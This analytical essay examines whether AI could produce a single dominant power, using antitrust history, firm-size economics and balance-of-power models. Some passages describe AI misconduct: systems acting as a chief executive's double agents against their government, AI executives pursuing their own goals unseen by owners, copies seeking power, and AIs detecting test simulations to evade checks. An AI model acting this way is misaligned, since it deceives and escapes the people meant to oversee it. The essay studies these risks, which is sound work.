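The record also does not rule out a steady risk of a permanent leader. If each new leader has the same chance of making its position permanent, 17 changes without a permanent leader are strong evidence only against chances above about 16% per change. With a 2% chance, 17 changes would produce no permanent leader about 71% of the time. But at one change every seven weeks, 2% per change is about 14% a year.

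Turnover among leading companies is better evidence about how a decisive race would begin. If the companies stay this close, the winner would start with a lead of weeks or a few months, and the winner might be whichever company happened to have its latest release at the right time.

The frequent changes of leader also depend on rivals being able to buy chips, raise money and study the models that the leader sells, and a leader could try to prevent this. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, by Stead and Hobbs, reports that Nvidia accounted for 83% of AI chip sales by value in early 2026, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. A developer that could outbid everyone for that capacity could keep newcomers from training a competitive model, even if its own researchers were no better than theirs. Stead and Hobbs note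 that rival countries or companies have often brought down leaders, and worry that a self-reinforcing lead in AI could end this pattern.

Hadshar shares this worry in *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, but lists ways it could prove wrong. Developers might come to rely less on huge training runs and more on the computing power a model uses while answering, which could let many more companies afford to compete. An AI research boom might also bring only a short period of fast growth.

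### Breaking up a company, or taking it over

Even a company that kept out every rival would still face its government.

By about 1880 John D. Rockefeller's Standard Oil controlled around 90% of American oil refining. Congress passed the Sherman Act, the first federal law against monopolies, in 1890. The government sued Standard Oil in 1906, and in 1911 the Supreme Court ordered it split into 34 companies. Its share of refining had fallen to roughly two thirds by then, partly because new oil fields in Texas had produced rivals such as Gulf and Texaco. Rockefeller kept his shares in the successor companies and became richer as their prices rose.

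The American government protected AT&T's monopoly for decades before breaking it up. In 1913, AT&T settled a dispute with the government by agreeing, among other things, to let independent telephone companies use its long-distance lines. It then ran most of the country's telephone system as a regulated monopoly until 1984, when it gave up its local networks to settle a lawsuit filed in 1974. The networks became seven regional companies, four of which have since merged into today's AT&T.

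An earlier settlement may be a better model for AI. In 1956 AT&T agreed to let other companies use its existing patents, including those on the transistor, free of charge. It also agreed to stay out of most businesses other than telephones. The company remained whole, but its technology spread to companies it couldn't control. A government that wanted several AI powers could make a leading company share its methods. Sharing would help less if the rivals lacked chips, and it would also give the methods to careless developers.

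Lawsuits are slow. The 1974 case against AT&T took more than seven years to settle, and at the recent pace the lead in AI would change hands more than 50 times in that period. Governments can take over a company much faster. In July 1918, during the First World War, Congress authorised the president to seize the telephone system, and the Post Office was in charge of it by the start of August. AT&T got it back a year later. If AI progress became very fast, seizure might be the only measure a government could carry out in time, and it would add the company's power to the government's.

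### The East India Company

The English East India Company had a large army, which no AI company has today. Queen Elizabeth I gave it a monopoly on English trade with Asia in 1600. After a series of wars, it gained the right to collect taxes in Bengal in 1765, and soon after 1800 it had about 200,000 soldiers, most of them Indian.

The British government had reasons to leave the East India Company alone. In 1767 the company agreed to pay the Treasury £400,000 a year, and many members of Parliament owned its shares. But the company overspent and asked for a rescue in 1772. Parliament lent it money and began to supervise its rule in India. Parliament then ended the company's trading monopolies in two steps, in 1813 and 1833. After the Indian rebellion of 1857, the Crown took over the company's territory and army.

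Parliament could do this because the company depended on Britain. Its directors and most of its shareholders lived there, the Royal Navy protected its ships, and it needed Parliament to renew its charter. It would have been much easier for the company to defy an Indian prince than the British government. That government took over what the company had held, and British rule lasted until 1947, so the company's end didn't divide power in India among more rulers.

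### Whether a company could overpower its own government

An AI company today depends on its government even more than the East India Company did. Its staff and offices are within reach of the police, and its data centres need a constant supply of electricity. It is also small by comparison. Hadshar points out that no company earns as much as 1% of world output. Axios reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had $70 billion in annual revenue, which would have to grow about 17-fold to reach 1%. If it tripled every year, that would take around two and a half years.

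Forethought's *AGI and World Government* compares three kinds of organisation that might be first to build AI with general human abilities: a private company, a single government and a group of governments. It argues that the company is least likely to become a world government in practice, because its home government starts with far more military and police power and can monitor it.

Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, describes how this check could fail. She expects armies and police forces to rely on AI to defend against other people's AI. For now a government can choose among similar products, but if AI research sped up enormously, one company's systems could become so strong that no others could defend against them. The army would then depend on the company it might need to stop. If the AI obeyed the company's chief executive, Cotra writes, the government would in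 effect be employing foreign double agents. The company could also keep its best AI to itself and use it to design weapons that threatened the American military.

Forethought and Cotra differ mainly on whether a government would act before it became dependent. Suppose a company needs six months from the first clear warning sign to become too strong to stop. A government that takes two months to notice and three to act has a month to spare. If the company hides the sign for two months, the government acts a month too late. Relying on AI companies for tax revenue could also delay a government. In a fictional scenario Hadshar uses to illustrate the danger, AI companies provide most federal tax revenue by 2032, and a president who tries to block a merger between two of them backs down after warnings of economic collapse.

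The US government would have struggled to notice such a sign in 2026. In September, President Trump and the heads of leading technology companies signed an agreement on controlling advanced AI. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, objects that it leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public body the power to receive reports or impose penalties. The same month, OpenAI confirmed that its AI agents had accessed websites of the Commerce Department and the stock-market regulator earlier in the year. The government has since begun to build more capacity for oversight. At its first meeting, in October, a new federal body called the Super Intelligence Force ordered work on a system for reporting incidents, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*. Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI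 that month, but over harm to children rather than its power.

Cotra considers three remedies. Keeping several companies at the same level would help, but she thinks it would be hard to arrange and would leave each of them less time to make its AI safe. She is more interested in a rule that companies must offer for sale any model they use internally. She would also require companies to train AI to obey the law and not the company, with internal controls to stop a chief executive from secretly changing that training. An independent body would have to check that companies complied with both rules.

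The rule on sales would conflict with current safety practice. OpenAI restricted its GPT-6 Cyber model to approved security customers, and PYMNTS reports that the model found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in Firefox during testing. If anyone could buy such a model, criminals could too. A weaker rule might let the government and a few rival developers use every internal model. The government would then know how strong the leader was, and the rivals could use the model to defend themselves, but the technology would spread less than it would with a public release.

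Training AI to obey the law would stop a chief executive from using it to seize power, but would do less to stop a government that could rewrite the law.

### Governments as the route to a single power

One reader of Cotra's essay replied that full or partial nationalisation was much more likely than a company overpowering a country. The president and his officials might then decide what goals the most advanced AI had and who could use it.

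nonplus (2026), in *Paths to extreme power concentration*, a post from November that also appeared in Forethought's newsletter, tries to put numbers on these possibilities. The pseudonymous author assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI reliably does what the people controlling it intend. On those assumptions, the post gives a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. Routes through AI company leaders add up to only about 8%, mainly because a company has to get past its own government.

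Most of the 23% involves a head of government. The two most likely routes in the post are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI, and a democratic leader who joins forces with a leading AI company. The second route is dangerous because the government that should restrain the company would be its partner.

These numbers are rough because they combine the author's gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates. The model adds consistency but little independent evidence. The numbers also depend on the assumptions. Someone who gave a 50% chance that superintelligence arrives this century and stays under human control would put this danger at about 11.5%, not counting the separate danger of AI escaping control.

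The 23% is the chance that fewer than 25 people control the future, and the chance of a singleton could be higher or lower. Three autocrats who each ruled a third of the world could control its future without forming a singleton, while a democratic world government could be a singleton in which many people share power.

Hadshar's scenario shows how a government could concentrate power without meaning to. Several American companies develop AI that can do AI research, and China is only months behind. The government combines the American projects under a secret council of officials and company executives. The leading company gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems and AI advisers, which quietly favour the company's interests. By 2035 the American economy has tripled while other countries have stagnated, and the executives could take over the council if they needed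 to.

That merger would reduce the number of powers, just as a conquest would. Before it, several companies could expose or outcompete one another, and officials could hire one company to check another's work. Afterwards, China would be the only rival. A check within the government might still work if officials, soldiers and taxpayers could refuse to cooperate, though Dean warns in *These Parchment Barriers* that automation could remove their leverage.

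Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told CBS in September 2026 that he worried as much about one government abusing AI as about one company doing so. In the interview, quoted in Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, he suggested some form of joint oversight by several elected governments. This would make it harder for any one leader to take control, because the others would have to agree or be deceived. He expected it to take years to arrange, and it would require countries to share authority over a technology that each might hope to lead.

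## Whether AI copies remove the limits on the size of organizations

A company that had beaten its rivals and escaped its government's control could still become too big to manage. In large organizations, employees pursue their own interests and leave things out of their reports, and the people at the top know little about what happens at the bottom. A workforce made up of copies of one AI might avoid these problems. Companies and governments could then grow far beyond their present size, and one of them might end up running everything.

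### Why firms stop growing

In *The Nature of the Firm*, the economist Ronald Coase (1937) asked why firms exist if people could, in principle, organize all production by buying and selling. A car designer, for example, could hire each engineer by the hour and buy each part from the cheapest seller. Coase answered that using a market has its own costs, because buyers have to find out prices, negotiate, and make a separate contract for each exchange. An employer replaces many of these contracts with one, in which the employee agrees to follow instructions within certain limits.

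Coase then asked why one big firm doesn't produce everything. He suggested that as a firm grows, each extra transaction may cost more to organize, and its managers may make worse use of workers and equipment. It may also have to pay more for what it needs, for example because some people would rather run a small business than a department of a large one. A firm therefore grows until organizing one more transaction costs it as much as using the market would, or as much as it would cost another firm to organize the same transaction. It reaches that point sooner if it works in many places, does many different things, or faces frequently changing prices.

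The economist Oliver Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, argued that the layers of managers between the top and the bottom limit a firm's size. He cited an experiment by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett in which 18 people drew an owl, each copying the previous person's drawing. The last drawing was recognizably a cat. Instructions going down a hierarchy and reports coming up are distorted in the same way. If each layer passes on 90% of an instruction, about 35% survives ten layers, compared with about 90% if each layer passes on 99%.

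A small improvement in each layer can therefore allow a much larger firm. In a simplified version of Williamson's model, each manager has ten subordinates, and each worker costs 1, including a share of the managers' pay. A worker produces goods worth 2 if instructions arrive intact, and proportionately less if they don't. If there are *n* layers and a share *α* of the instructions survives each one, the profit per worker is 2*α*^*n* − 1.

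| Layers | Workers | Profit per worker, 90% passed on | Profit per worker, 99% passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| 6 | 1 million | 0.06 | 0.88 |
| 7 | 10 million | −0.04 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 10 billion | −0.30 | 0.81 |

At 90%, total profit is highest with six layers, and a seventh would cause a loss. At 99%, the firm could employ everyone on Earth and still make money. Even then, profit per worker falls with each layer, so small firms would do better unless size brought some other saving, such as a lower training cost for each AI model sold.

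The loss also depends on how managers supervise. The economist Guillermo Calvo and a colleague showed that the height of a hierarchy need not limit a firm's size if employees can't tell when someone is checking their work, but it may if they can. A company could test its AI workers in simulations that look just like real work, so that they couldn't tell when they were being checked. This would stop working if the AIs learned to spot the simulations.

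### The case for much larger organizations

Carl Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) considers software that imitates a particular person's brain well enough to do that person's job. A company could save such an emulation at its most alert, run a copy for an hour, delete it, and start a fresh copy on the next task. It could also try different teaching methods on a million copies and build the next generation from the copies that did best.

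Emulations that cared only about their own survival would resist deletion. Shulman uses the term "superorganism" for a group whose members accept deletion for the sake of shared aims. He thinks some people already hold views that would let them join one. In a survey of philosophers, more than a third leaned toward the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere.

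Deleting copies would also help keep a superorganism loyal. The group could test one version of an emulation exhaustively, make any number of copies, and replace each copy before experience could change its values.

In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, the computer engineer Wei Dai (2019) argues that AIs could reduce the costs of coordinating a large company if they all tried to do what one person wanted, even if they had no shared values of their own. Such a company would have no office politics, spend little on monitoring, and lose no internal deals because one department hid information from another. These costs now grow faster than the number of employees, and Dai thinks they are why companies stop growing even where size would make them more efficient.

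One gain comes from merging monopolies in different industries. Suppose that one monopoly sells software to another, which uses it in a product. Neither has any other costs, and customers buy 100 − *p* units at a price of *p*. The software company earns the most by charging 50, and the other company then earns the most by adding 25. Customers therefore pay 75 and buy 25 units, and the two companies earn a combined profit of 1,875. A single owner would charge 50, sell 50 units and earn 2,500. Separate companies could get the same result by contract, but they would have to agree on how to divide the gain.

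The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *What fully automated firms will look like*, expects copying to change management more than ordinary work. A company could copy its best engineers, or a team that had worked well together. Google could replace its 30,000 middle managers with copies of an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and a central AI could learn from everything the copies saw. The copies might communicate by sharing the numbers that represent information inside a model, which Patel thinks would almost eliminate misunderstandings. He says he is only 25% sure that automated firms will work roughly this way.

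Small firms could have many of the same advantages. If a developer rents out its best AI engineer, a company with five customers can use the same engineer as Google. The developer gains from size because it can spread the cost of training over many copies, but its customers don't have to be large. A developer that kept the engineer for itself would gain a much larger advantage over other companies.

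### Cheaper markets

AI could also make it easier for firms to buy what they need from others. An AI agent could compare thousands of suppliers, negotiate with their agents and check the contracts. Coase noted that most inventions lower both the cost of organizing work inside a firm and the cost of using the market. He gave the example of the telephone, which would make firms smaller if it lowered the second cost more than the first.

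Suppose that organizing a firm's *n*th transaction costs *a* + *bn*, and that buying the same thing on the market costs *m*. The firm grows until the two are equal, at

*n*\* = (*m* − *a*)/*b*.

| Effect of AI | *a* | *b* | *m* | Transactions inside the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0.01 | 10 | 800 |
| Halves all three costs | 1 | 0.005 | 5 | 800 |
| Halves internal costs, cuts market costs by three quarters | 1 | 0.005 | 2.5 | 300 |
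| Halves *a* and *m*, cuts *b* by nine tenths | 1 | 0.001 | 5 | 4,000 |

If all costs fall by the same proportion, the firm's size does not change. Dai and Patel in effect predict that *b*, the rate at which internal costs rise with size, will fall much more than the cost of using a market. If *b* fell to zero while *a* stayed below *m*, the firm could grow without limit.

Patel asks why a company would pay another firm's markup when it could copy the necessary workers itself. One reason is that the other firm may own something that copying workers can't supply. Patel gives the example of General Motors, which could hire or clone engineers as good as Tesla's and still lack the data from millions of hours of driving that trained Tesla's software.

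The economist Robin Hanson replied to Shulman in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He argues that property rights, contracts and trade could provide most of the gains Shulman expects from shared values, and at less cost. An emulation could agree before its creation to start with certain resources and to end when it could no longer pay to keep running. Emulations would need property rights anyway, to protect them from theft by copies of other people. Once courts and police existed, applying the same rules to copies of one emulation would cost little extra.

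### Loyalty and local knowledge

Copying an AI doesn't always produce an ally. If an AI wants a particular company to prosper, its copy will want the same. But if an AI wants power for itself, its copy will want power for the copy, and the two will be rivals. Shulman points out that even an emulation that cared only about its own future selves would have reason to prevent this rivalry. If it planned to split into two and cared equally about both future selves, it would want each to care about the other, so it might change its own values before the split.

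Copies that begin with the same values can also drift apart as they learn from different experiences. Suppose each copy has a 0.1% chance per day of drifting away from its original goals. If a company runs a million copies, about 1,000 will have drifted after a day and about 306,000 after a year. Replacing the copies every day would keep the number at about 1,000 or below, but each copy would lose what it had learned that day unless something recorded it.

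Much of what an organization needs to know is local, such as which bridge has closed or why customers in one town have stopped buying. Patel answers that the copies could specialize and the central AI could absorb what they learn. Hanson doubts that this would be easy, because there may be no simple way to combine minds that have adapted to different jobs, and the single version that is best on average may be worse at each job than a specialist. He also doubts that an organization could separate a mind's values from the rest of what the mind has learned. If it couldn't, the organization would have to choose between loyal copies and well-informed ones.

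Even perfectly loyal copies would produce more information than one mind could take in. Suppose a million AI workers each write 10,000 tokens a day, and one copy of the manager can read a million tokens at a time. Reading the day's 10 billion tokens would take 10,000 copies. If each summarized its share in 10,000 tokens, 100 more copies could read those summaries and condense them in the same way for one final copy. That copy would read only one ten-thousandth as much text as the workers wrote. Even if it trusted every layer below it, it would depend on them to guess which details mattered.

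An organization also needs to find out when it is wrong. Patel draws on the writer Gwern Branwen, who argues that internal planning has to be checked against some measure of success outside the organization, such as profit and loss. If a company makes its own motors for $120 and an outside supplier offers them for $90, the company learns that its motors are too expensive. If it has bought every supplier, it won't get such an offer. Patel therefore doesn't think it is inevitable that one firm will take over the whole economy.

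A very large organization could imitate a market by making its departments compete and giving more computing power to the ones that did best, though it would have to keep the competition honest. But departments run by copies of one AI might all make the same mistake, while independent companies are more likely to try different approaches.

### Measured costs of coordination among AI agents

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single AI agents with teams of agents on six kinds of task, including financial analysis, web browsing, office work and software engineering. They tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, all with the same tools and computing budget.

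Whether a team helped depended mainly on the task. On financial analysis, where agents could work on separate parts of a problem, a team with a central coordinator did 80.8% better than a single agent. On web browsing, agents that communicated directly with one another did 9.2% better. Every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent at planning in a game, where each step depends on the ones before it. Adding agents tended to make results worse on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than 45% of the time.

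Kim and colleagues attribute the losses to how teams divide information. A single agent has everything it has done in one memory, while team members have to compress what they know into messages. Sending and reading those messages uses up part of the budget that could go to the task. Errors also grew 17.2-fold when agents worked separately and the system simply combined their answers, compared with 4.4-fold when a central agent checked the work first. AI managers may therefore be useful for catching honest mistakes even if every worker is loyal.

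The agents had no careers or pay to compete for, so conflicting interests probably caused little of these losses. Dai's argument is about losses from conflicting interests, so the experiments do little to test it. They are stronger evidence against Patel's claim of near-perfect communication, though agents that could share their internal states might lose less than agents that send messages. The experiments also kept budgets equal, but a company with computing power to spare could give every agent a full budget, and its teams might then do better, at a higher cost.

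The results are also hard to generalize. Kim and colleagues' statistical model accounts for only about 37% of the variation in performance, although it correctly predicted the best team structure for 87% of the configurations held back for testing.

Larger teams can also spend a larger share of their effort on coordination. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), the software engineer Fred Brooks argued that adding programmers to a late project makes it later, partly because more people have to talk to one another. Eight people form 28 pairs, and 16 people form 120. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports a similar pattern in AI teams building web applications. The number of tokens each agent used fell until the team had about eight agents, then rose, so doubling the team beyond that size more than doubled total token use. But token counts don't measure how good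 the applications were, and a bigger project might have enough separate work for a bigger team.

Organizing the agents in a hierarchy avoids most of the links between pairs. If 1,000 agents report to 100 coordinators, who report to ten, who report to one, the organization needs 1,110 links, compared with 499,500 if every pair of workers talked. But messages then pass through several layers, which brings back some of the losses Williamson described. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) recommends comparing designs that differ by a single agent to see whether the extra agent is worth its cost. This is close to Coase's rule for deciding whether a firm should take on one more transaction.

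### What larger organizations would do to the number of powers

AI copies seem most likely to remove the limits that come from scarce talent and conflicting interests, if developers can make the copies loyal and keep them loyal. Better AI could also make it easier to gather local knowledge and to divide up work whose parts depend on one another, but both would still take time and resources. An organization of loyal copies would still need another way to find out whether its plans were good.

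Human owners might find it even harder to oversee their companies. Patel expects AI executives to know almost everything about a company while its shareholders know no more than they do now. If the executives had goals of their own, the owners could lose control of the company without anyone outside noticing.

Organizations could therefore become much larger without becoming a single power. Dai thinks some countries might put all their productive resources under one AI, perhaps one loyal to a supreme leader, and outcompete countries that refused. In such a country, every company would become part of the government. But if the United States and China both did this and their efficiency rose equally, neither would gain on the other. If only one did, and its economy grew by 10% a year while its rival's grew by 5%, it would take about 15 years to double its size relative to the rival. The rival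 would have time to adopt the same system, though this wouldn't help if the first country's AI were too far ahead.

Shulman also gives a military reason to worry about a difference between countries. If a country could destroy its rival by striking first but would lose 90% of its inhabitants to retaliation, people would see that loss as a catastrophe, but a superorganism could see it as much like the routine deletion of copies, as long as it could build new hardware and run them again. Threatening its population would therefore do little to deter it, so the rival would have to threaten its hardware, its saved copies or whatever else it valued.

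## Balancing coalitions and the number of great powers

A leader that is stronger than any one rival may still be weaker than all of them together. If the rivals combine in time, several powers can survive even though technology or size favours one of them. Scholars of international relations call this balancing.

Balancing usually happens in four steps. One power grows faster than the others. The others decide that it could soon threaten them. They arm, form an alliance, or do both. The rising power then faces a coalition it can't beat, and either stops expanding or loses a war, as Napoleon did after Britain, Russia, Prussia and Austria combined against him in 1813. Each power only has to want to survive, and doesn't need to care about the balance or like its allies.

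### Which divisions of power let everyone survive

In *A Theory of the Balance of Power in International Systems* (1986), Niou and Ordeshook worked out mathematically when balancing should succeed. In a simplified version of their model, the powers hold 100 units of resources in total. A coalition with more than half of the units can defeat everyone else without losing any units, then divide the losers' units among its members. Every power knows how many units the others have. Each wants more, but puts its own survival first.

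Suppose three powers have 45, 30 and 25 units. Any two can defeat the third, so all three are in danger. But a threatened power can save itself by giving units to one of its attackers. If the powers with 45 and 30 threaten the one with 25, it can give 5 units to the strongest power, which then has 50, exactly half the total.

The strongest power couldn't do better by fighting. If it helped to destroy the weakest, only two powers would remain, and whichever had more than half of the resources could destroy the other. Its partner would therefore insist on an equal split, which would also leave the strongest with 50 units. Once one power has exactly half, the division stops changing, because the other two together can't beat it and neither will help it gain a 51st unit, which would let it destroy them both.

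| Attackers | Target | Cheapest payment that saves the target | Resulting division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 and 30 | 25 | 5 units to the power with 45 | 50, 30, 20 |
| 45 and 25 | 30 | 5 units to the power with 45 | 50, 25, 25 |
| 30 and 25 | 45 | 20 units to the power with 30 | 25, 50, 25 |

Every state survives in all three cases, though the strongest could lose 20 of its 45 units. Ordeshook, Niou and Rose, who extended the model in a 1989 book, therefore distinguish two kinds of stability. A system is stable if no state faces a loss of sovereignty. It also has "resource stability" if the distribution of wealth and power can change only because some economies grow faster than others. A system divided 45, 30 and 25 has only the first kind of stability, while one divided 50, 30 and 20 has both.

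If three powers have 55, 25 and 20 units, the largest can beat the other two together, 55 to 45. It needs no partner, so the others can't get it to hold back by offering it something, and it becomes the only power. With three powers, then, all of them survive as long as none has more than half the units.

With more than three powers, a weak one can disappear even if nobody has a majority. A power is safe only if some winning coalition would lose without it. Suppose four powers have 30, 30, 30 and 10 units of resources. Any two of the larger ones can win, so nobody needs the smallest, and its 10 units aren't enough to raise anyone to 50. The other three can divide its resources and would then be safe with about 33 each, leaving the world with one fewer power but still multipolar.

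Wagner, in *The Theory of Games and the Balance of Power* (1986), used a different kind of game and found that systems of two, three, four or five actors can all be stable when one actor's gain is always another's loss. In one well-defined sense, three is the most stable number. Wagner also found that conflicts of interest promote stability. If any gain for one power hurts the others, they always have a reason to oppose it.

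These models assume that the larger side always wins. If defence were easier than attack, a leader would need more than half. For example, if an attacker needed twice the defenders' resources, the leader in the division of 55, 25 and 20 would fail against the other two together, since it would need 90 units. But it could still defeat either of them alone, which would take only 50 or 40. Whether more than one power survives would then depend on whether the two weaker powers defend each other.

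### Why balancing fails

Rivals might not join forces against a leader, because each may hope that the others will do the work. Suppose that containing the leader is worth 8 to each of five rivals, and that the total cost is 10 however many share it. If all five split the cost equally, each pays 2 and gains 6. But if the other four would contain the leader anyway, any one rival can stay out, pay nothing and gain 8. If several reason this way, the coalition may be too small or may never form.

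A weak power may also join the stronger side, which scholars call bandwagoning. In the example above, the power with 20 units might expect the one with 25 to lose anyway and offer to help the leader in return for some of the spoils. This is dangerous for the weak power. If it received 5 of the 25 captured units, it would have 25 and the leader 75, and the leader could destroy it next. It would be safe only if it received at least 13.3 units, more than half of the spoils, and a leader that could win alone has little reason to give it that much. The weak power may still prefer this risk to immediate defeat. The political scientist Robert Powell modelled three states in *In the Shadow of Power* (1999) and found no general tendency for them to balance.

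Ceding resources to the leader, which saves the threatened power in Niou and Ordeshook's model, has a similar drawback in practice. If a small gain in resources greatly improves the leader's chance of winning a war, each concession lets it demand another, until the weaker side has almost nothing left. If it changes the odds only slightly, the concessions stop at a stable division of resources.

Rivals can also see the danger too late. If the power with 45 units grows 10% a year relative to the others, it will have more than half of all resources in a little over two years. By then, the other two have to notice the trend, agree that it will continue, and act, even though the leader may still be peaceful. They would have just over nine years if an attacker needed twice the defenders' resources to win. Ordeshook and his colleagues extended their model to include unequal growth, geography, the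 costs of war and the possibility of attacking a rising power early.

### One, two or many great powers

Political scientists have also argued about how many great powers make the world most stable, though much of the argument is about war.

Waltz thought two powers would keep the peace better than several, because each side knows where the threat comes from and can respond mainly by building up its own forces. With several powers, each depends more on allies, which might desert it or drag it into their own quarrels.

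Deutsch and Singer expected the opposite, partly because each power has less attention for any one rival when there are more powers. Among five powers, each can give a rival only 25% of its attention on average, compared with all of it when there are two. If an arms race needs two countries to concentrate on each other, it should be rarer when there are more powers. More powers also have more opportunities to trade and cooperate, and two countries that disagree about one issue may need each other on another.

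Waltz predicted that the United States' lead after the collapse of the Soviet Union would not last long. Wohlforth's *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999) argued that it was both durable and peaceful. He thought no state would be able to match the United States in any of the main elements of power for many decades. Earlier coalitions had formed against continental powers such as France and Germany, which threatened their neighbours by land, whereas the United States has an ocean on either side. An alliance also uses its members' resources less efficiently than a single state uses its own. He thought the main danger to the system was that the United States might withdraw from international affairs.

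Wohlforth expected peace because no state could hope to replace the United States as leader, and the United States had reasons to manage security around the world. Monteiro (2011), in *Unrest Assured*, replied that a single leader can fight smaller states that defy it, and that smaller states can fight one another. By his count, the United States had been at war for 13 of the 22 years since the end of the Cold War. Monteiro disputes the claim about peace, so Wohlforth could still be right that the lead would last.

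| Author | War | Survival |
|---|---|---|
| Waltz | Major war is least likely with two powers | A world of several powers is the hardest to end |
| Deutsch and Singer | War is less likely with more powers | Several powers last longer than two rigid blocs, but not forever |
| Wagner | At least one division of power brings peace in each type of system | Three powers are the most stable in one sense |
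| Wohlforth | War is less likely with one leader | One leader can stay ahead for decades |
| Monteiro | One leader doesn't bring peace | Does not challenge the claim that the lead can last |

The United States' lead in the decades after 1991 suggests that one country can be far ahead without provoking a coalition against it or absorbing the others. Nuclear weapons may explain both, because a country that can destroy an attacker's cities can feel safe without allies, and the leader can't conquer it. Despite its lead, the United States could not stop India and Pakistan from testing nuclear weapons in 1998.

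In 2023, *Foreign Affairs* published *The Long Unipolar Moment?*, a set of replies to a newer defence of the unipolar view by Wohlforth and Stephen Brooks. One reply argues that a country can influence major international decisions without the best technology, as long as it has enough that is good enough. China had almost no computer industry in the late 1980s and is now a major producer of chips, so it is unclear that America's technological lead would decide a war between them.

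### What the statistical tests found

Tests of the link between polarity and war have given mixed results. *Capability Distribution, Uncertainty, and Major Power War* (Singer, Bremer and Stuckey, 1972) compared how concentrated power was with how much war the major powers fought between 1820 and 1965. In the 19th century there was less war when power was more evenly spread, but in the 20th there was less when it was more concentrated. Later work looked separately at how evenly military and economic strength was spread and how far countries had divided into rival alliances, and found some support both for Waltz and for Deutsch and Singer.

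The only clearly bipolar period since 1815 was the Cold War, which was also when both leading powers first had nuclear weapons. With such a small sample, statistics can't separate the effect of having two great powers from the effect of nuclear weapons.

A more useful test for the survival of several powers is whether coalitions form when one country gets ahead. Levy and Thompson (2010), in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, studied five centuries and found that coalitions often formed against the strongest land power in Europe, but much less often against the leading sea power. When power in the wider maritime world became more concentrated, coalitions against the leader became fewer and smaller. Their explanation is that sea powers mostly want markets, which other great powers find less threatening than an army on their border.

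An AI leader could seem less dangerous for a long time, as sea powers like the United States and Britain did because the ocean separated them from other countries. A company or country that sells useful AI services gives its customers a reason to want it to succeed. But the same technology could let it attack any of them from a distance, and an ocean would not slow a cyberattack.

### Would AI powers balance one another?

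Some writers on AI expect coalitions to keep any one AI system from taking over. They draw a comparison with strategy games such as Civilization, in which more land supports more cities, which produce the research and soldiers to take more land. Against computer opponents, a player who gets well ahead usually wins. Human opponents understand how the advantage compounds, so they ally against the leader, and many games end with two blocs of nearly equal strength.

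On this view, if several advanced AI systems appeared at about the same time, the strongest could beat any one rival but not a coalition. Later, as they all approached the limits of technology, growth would slow and the leader would lose its chance to break away. A few AI powers might then last indefinitely, even through random shocks. This could happen even if they formed only two blocs, as long as neither bloc merged into a single power and defeated the other.

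Fast growth is the most obvious problem for a balancing coalition. Suppose a leader has four followers, each four months behind, and each side's strength is proportional to its capability. If capability doubles every four months, the leader is twice as strong as each follower, and the coalition wins by 4 to 2. If capability doubles every two months, the sides are equal. If it doubles every month, the leader wins by 16 to 4, and it would take 16 followers to match it.

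*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimated that effective compute grows about 3.1-fold every four months. At that rate, a coalition of four followers, each four months behind the leader, would win narrowly, by 4 to 3.1. The leading American companies are less than four months apart, which helps the coalition. But effective compute may be a poor measure of strength in a conflict, and adding up the followers' compute could overstate their strength, because four weaker AI systems might never find a software flaw that one stronger system finds in an hour.

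The followers also have to know how strong the leader is. In Civilization, players can usually see how large their rivals' territories are. An AI developer can keep its best model for internal use, and better algorithms don't show up in satellite photographs the way a new data centre does. Suppose that one of five equal developers begins doubling its strength relative to the others every month. After two months it can match the other four together. If they find out only when it releases a product in the third month, they will be too late to match it. Coordination is also easier in the game, because players send messages instantly and care only about winning. AI systems might coordinate as easily, but governments have elections, budgets and other disputes to deal with.

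AI powers could strengthen a coalition by copying their best model to one another. This could take an afternoon, whereas human allies may need years to train on one another's aircraft, and each member could run the model on its own chips. They would need to trust one another a great deal, because nobody can take back a copied model when the alliance ends. Copying also makes conquest more rewarding, because a captured data centre could be running the leader's AI the same day, whereas a newly conquered province may use more resources than it provides for years. A leader that defeated its rivals one at a time would therefore grow stronger with each victory, so the rivals would have to form a coalition before the first fight.

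Balancing coalitions would not matter if the leader could disable everyone else at once. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* describes a "dominance doctrine" whose supporters expect the first country with superintelligence to be able to do this. Some of them want a coalition of democracies to stay ahead in AI and then press other countries to accept limits on its spread. Such a coalition would make balancing harder because the countries most able to resist the leader would be supporting it.

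### Companies and states in the balance

Companies and governments would also form different coalitions. Anthropic and DeepSeek can't sign a defence pact against OpenAI because their governments would stop them, and competition law limits how far rival companies can coordinate. A serious coalition would probably consist of states, with AI companies among the resources they brought to it.

In the coalition model, the outcome can then depend on how much governments control those companies. In *The AI Balance of Power* (2026), Segal calls the AI world bipolar. As of May 2025, the United States had about 75% of the world's graphics processor cluster performance, and China had 15%. If that share measured strength and the American government controlled all of it, no coalition could match the United States.

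Suppose that three American companies each controlled 25% of the total and acted independently, while China controlled 15% and everyone else 10%. No one would have a majority, and even the smallest would matter, because two American companies with 50% between them would need one more partner to win. All five would survive. If the American government took over the three companies, it would control 75%, and a stable division would become one that a single power could end.

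A country's power includes much more than chips. China, for example, has nuclear weapons and a huge manufacturing industry. Other countries can weaken a leader by withholding something it needs, as the Netherlands could with chipmaking machines, so a coalition doesn't always have to match the leader's strength.

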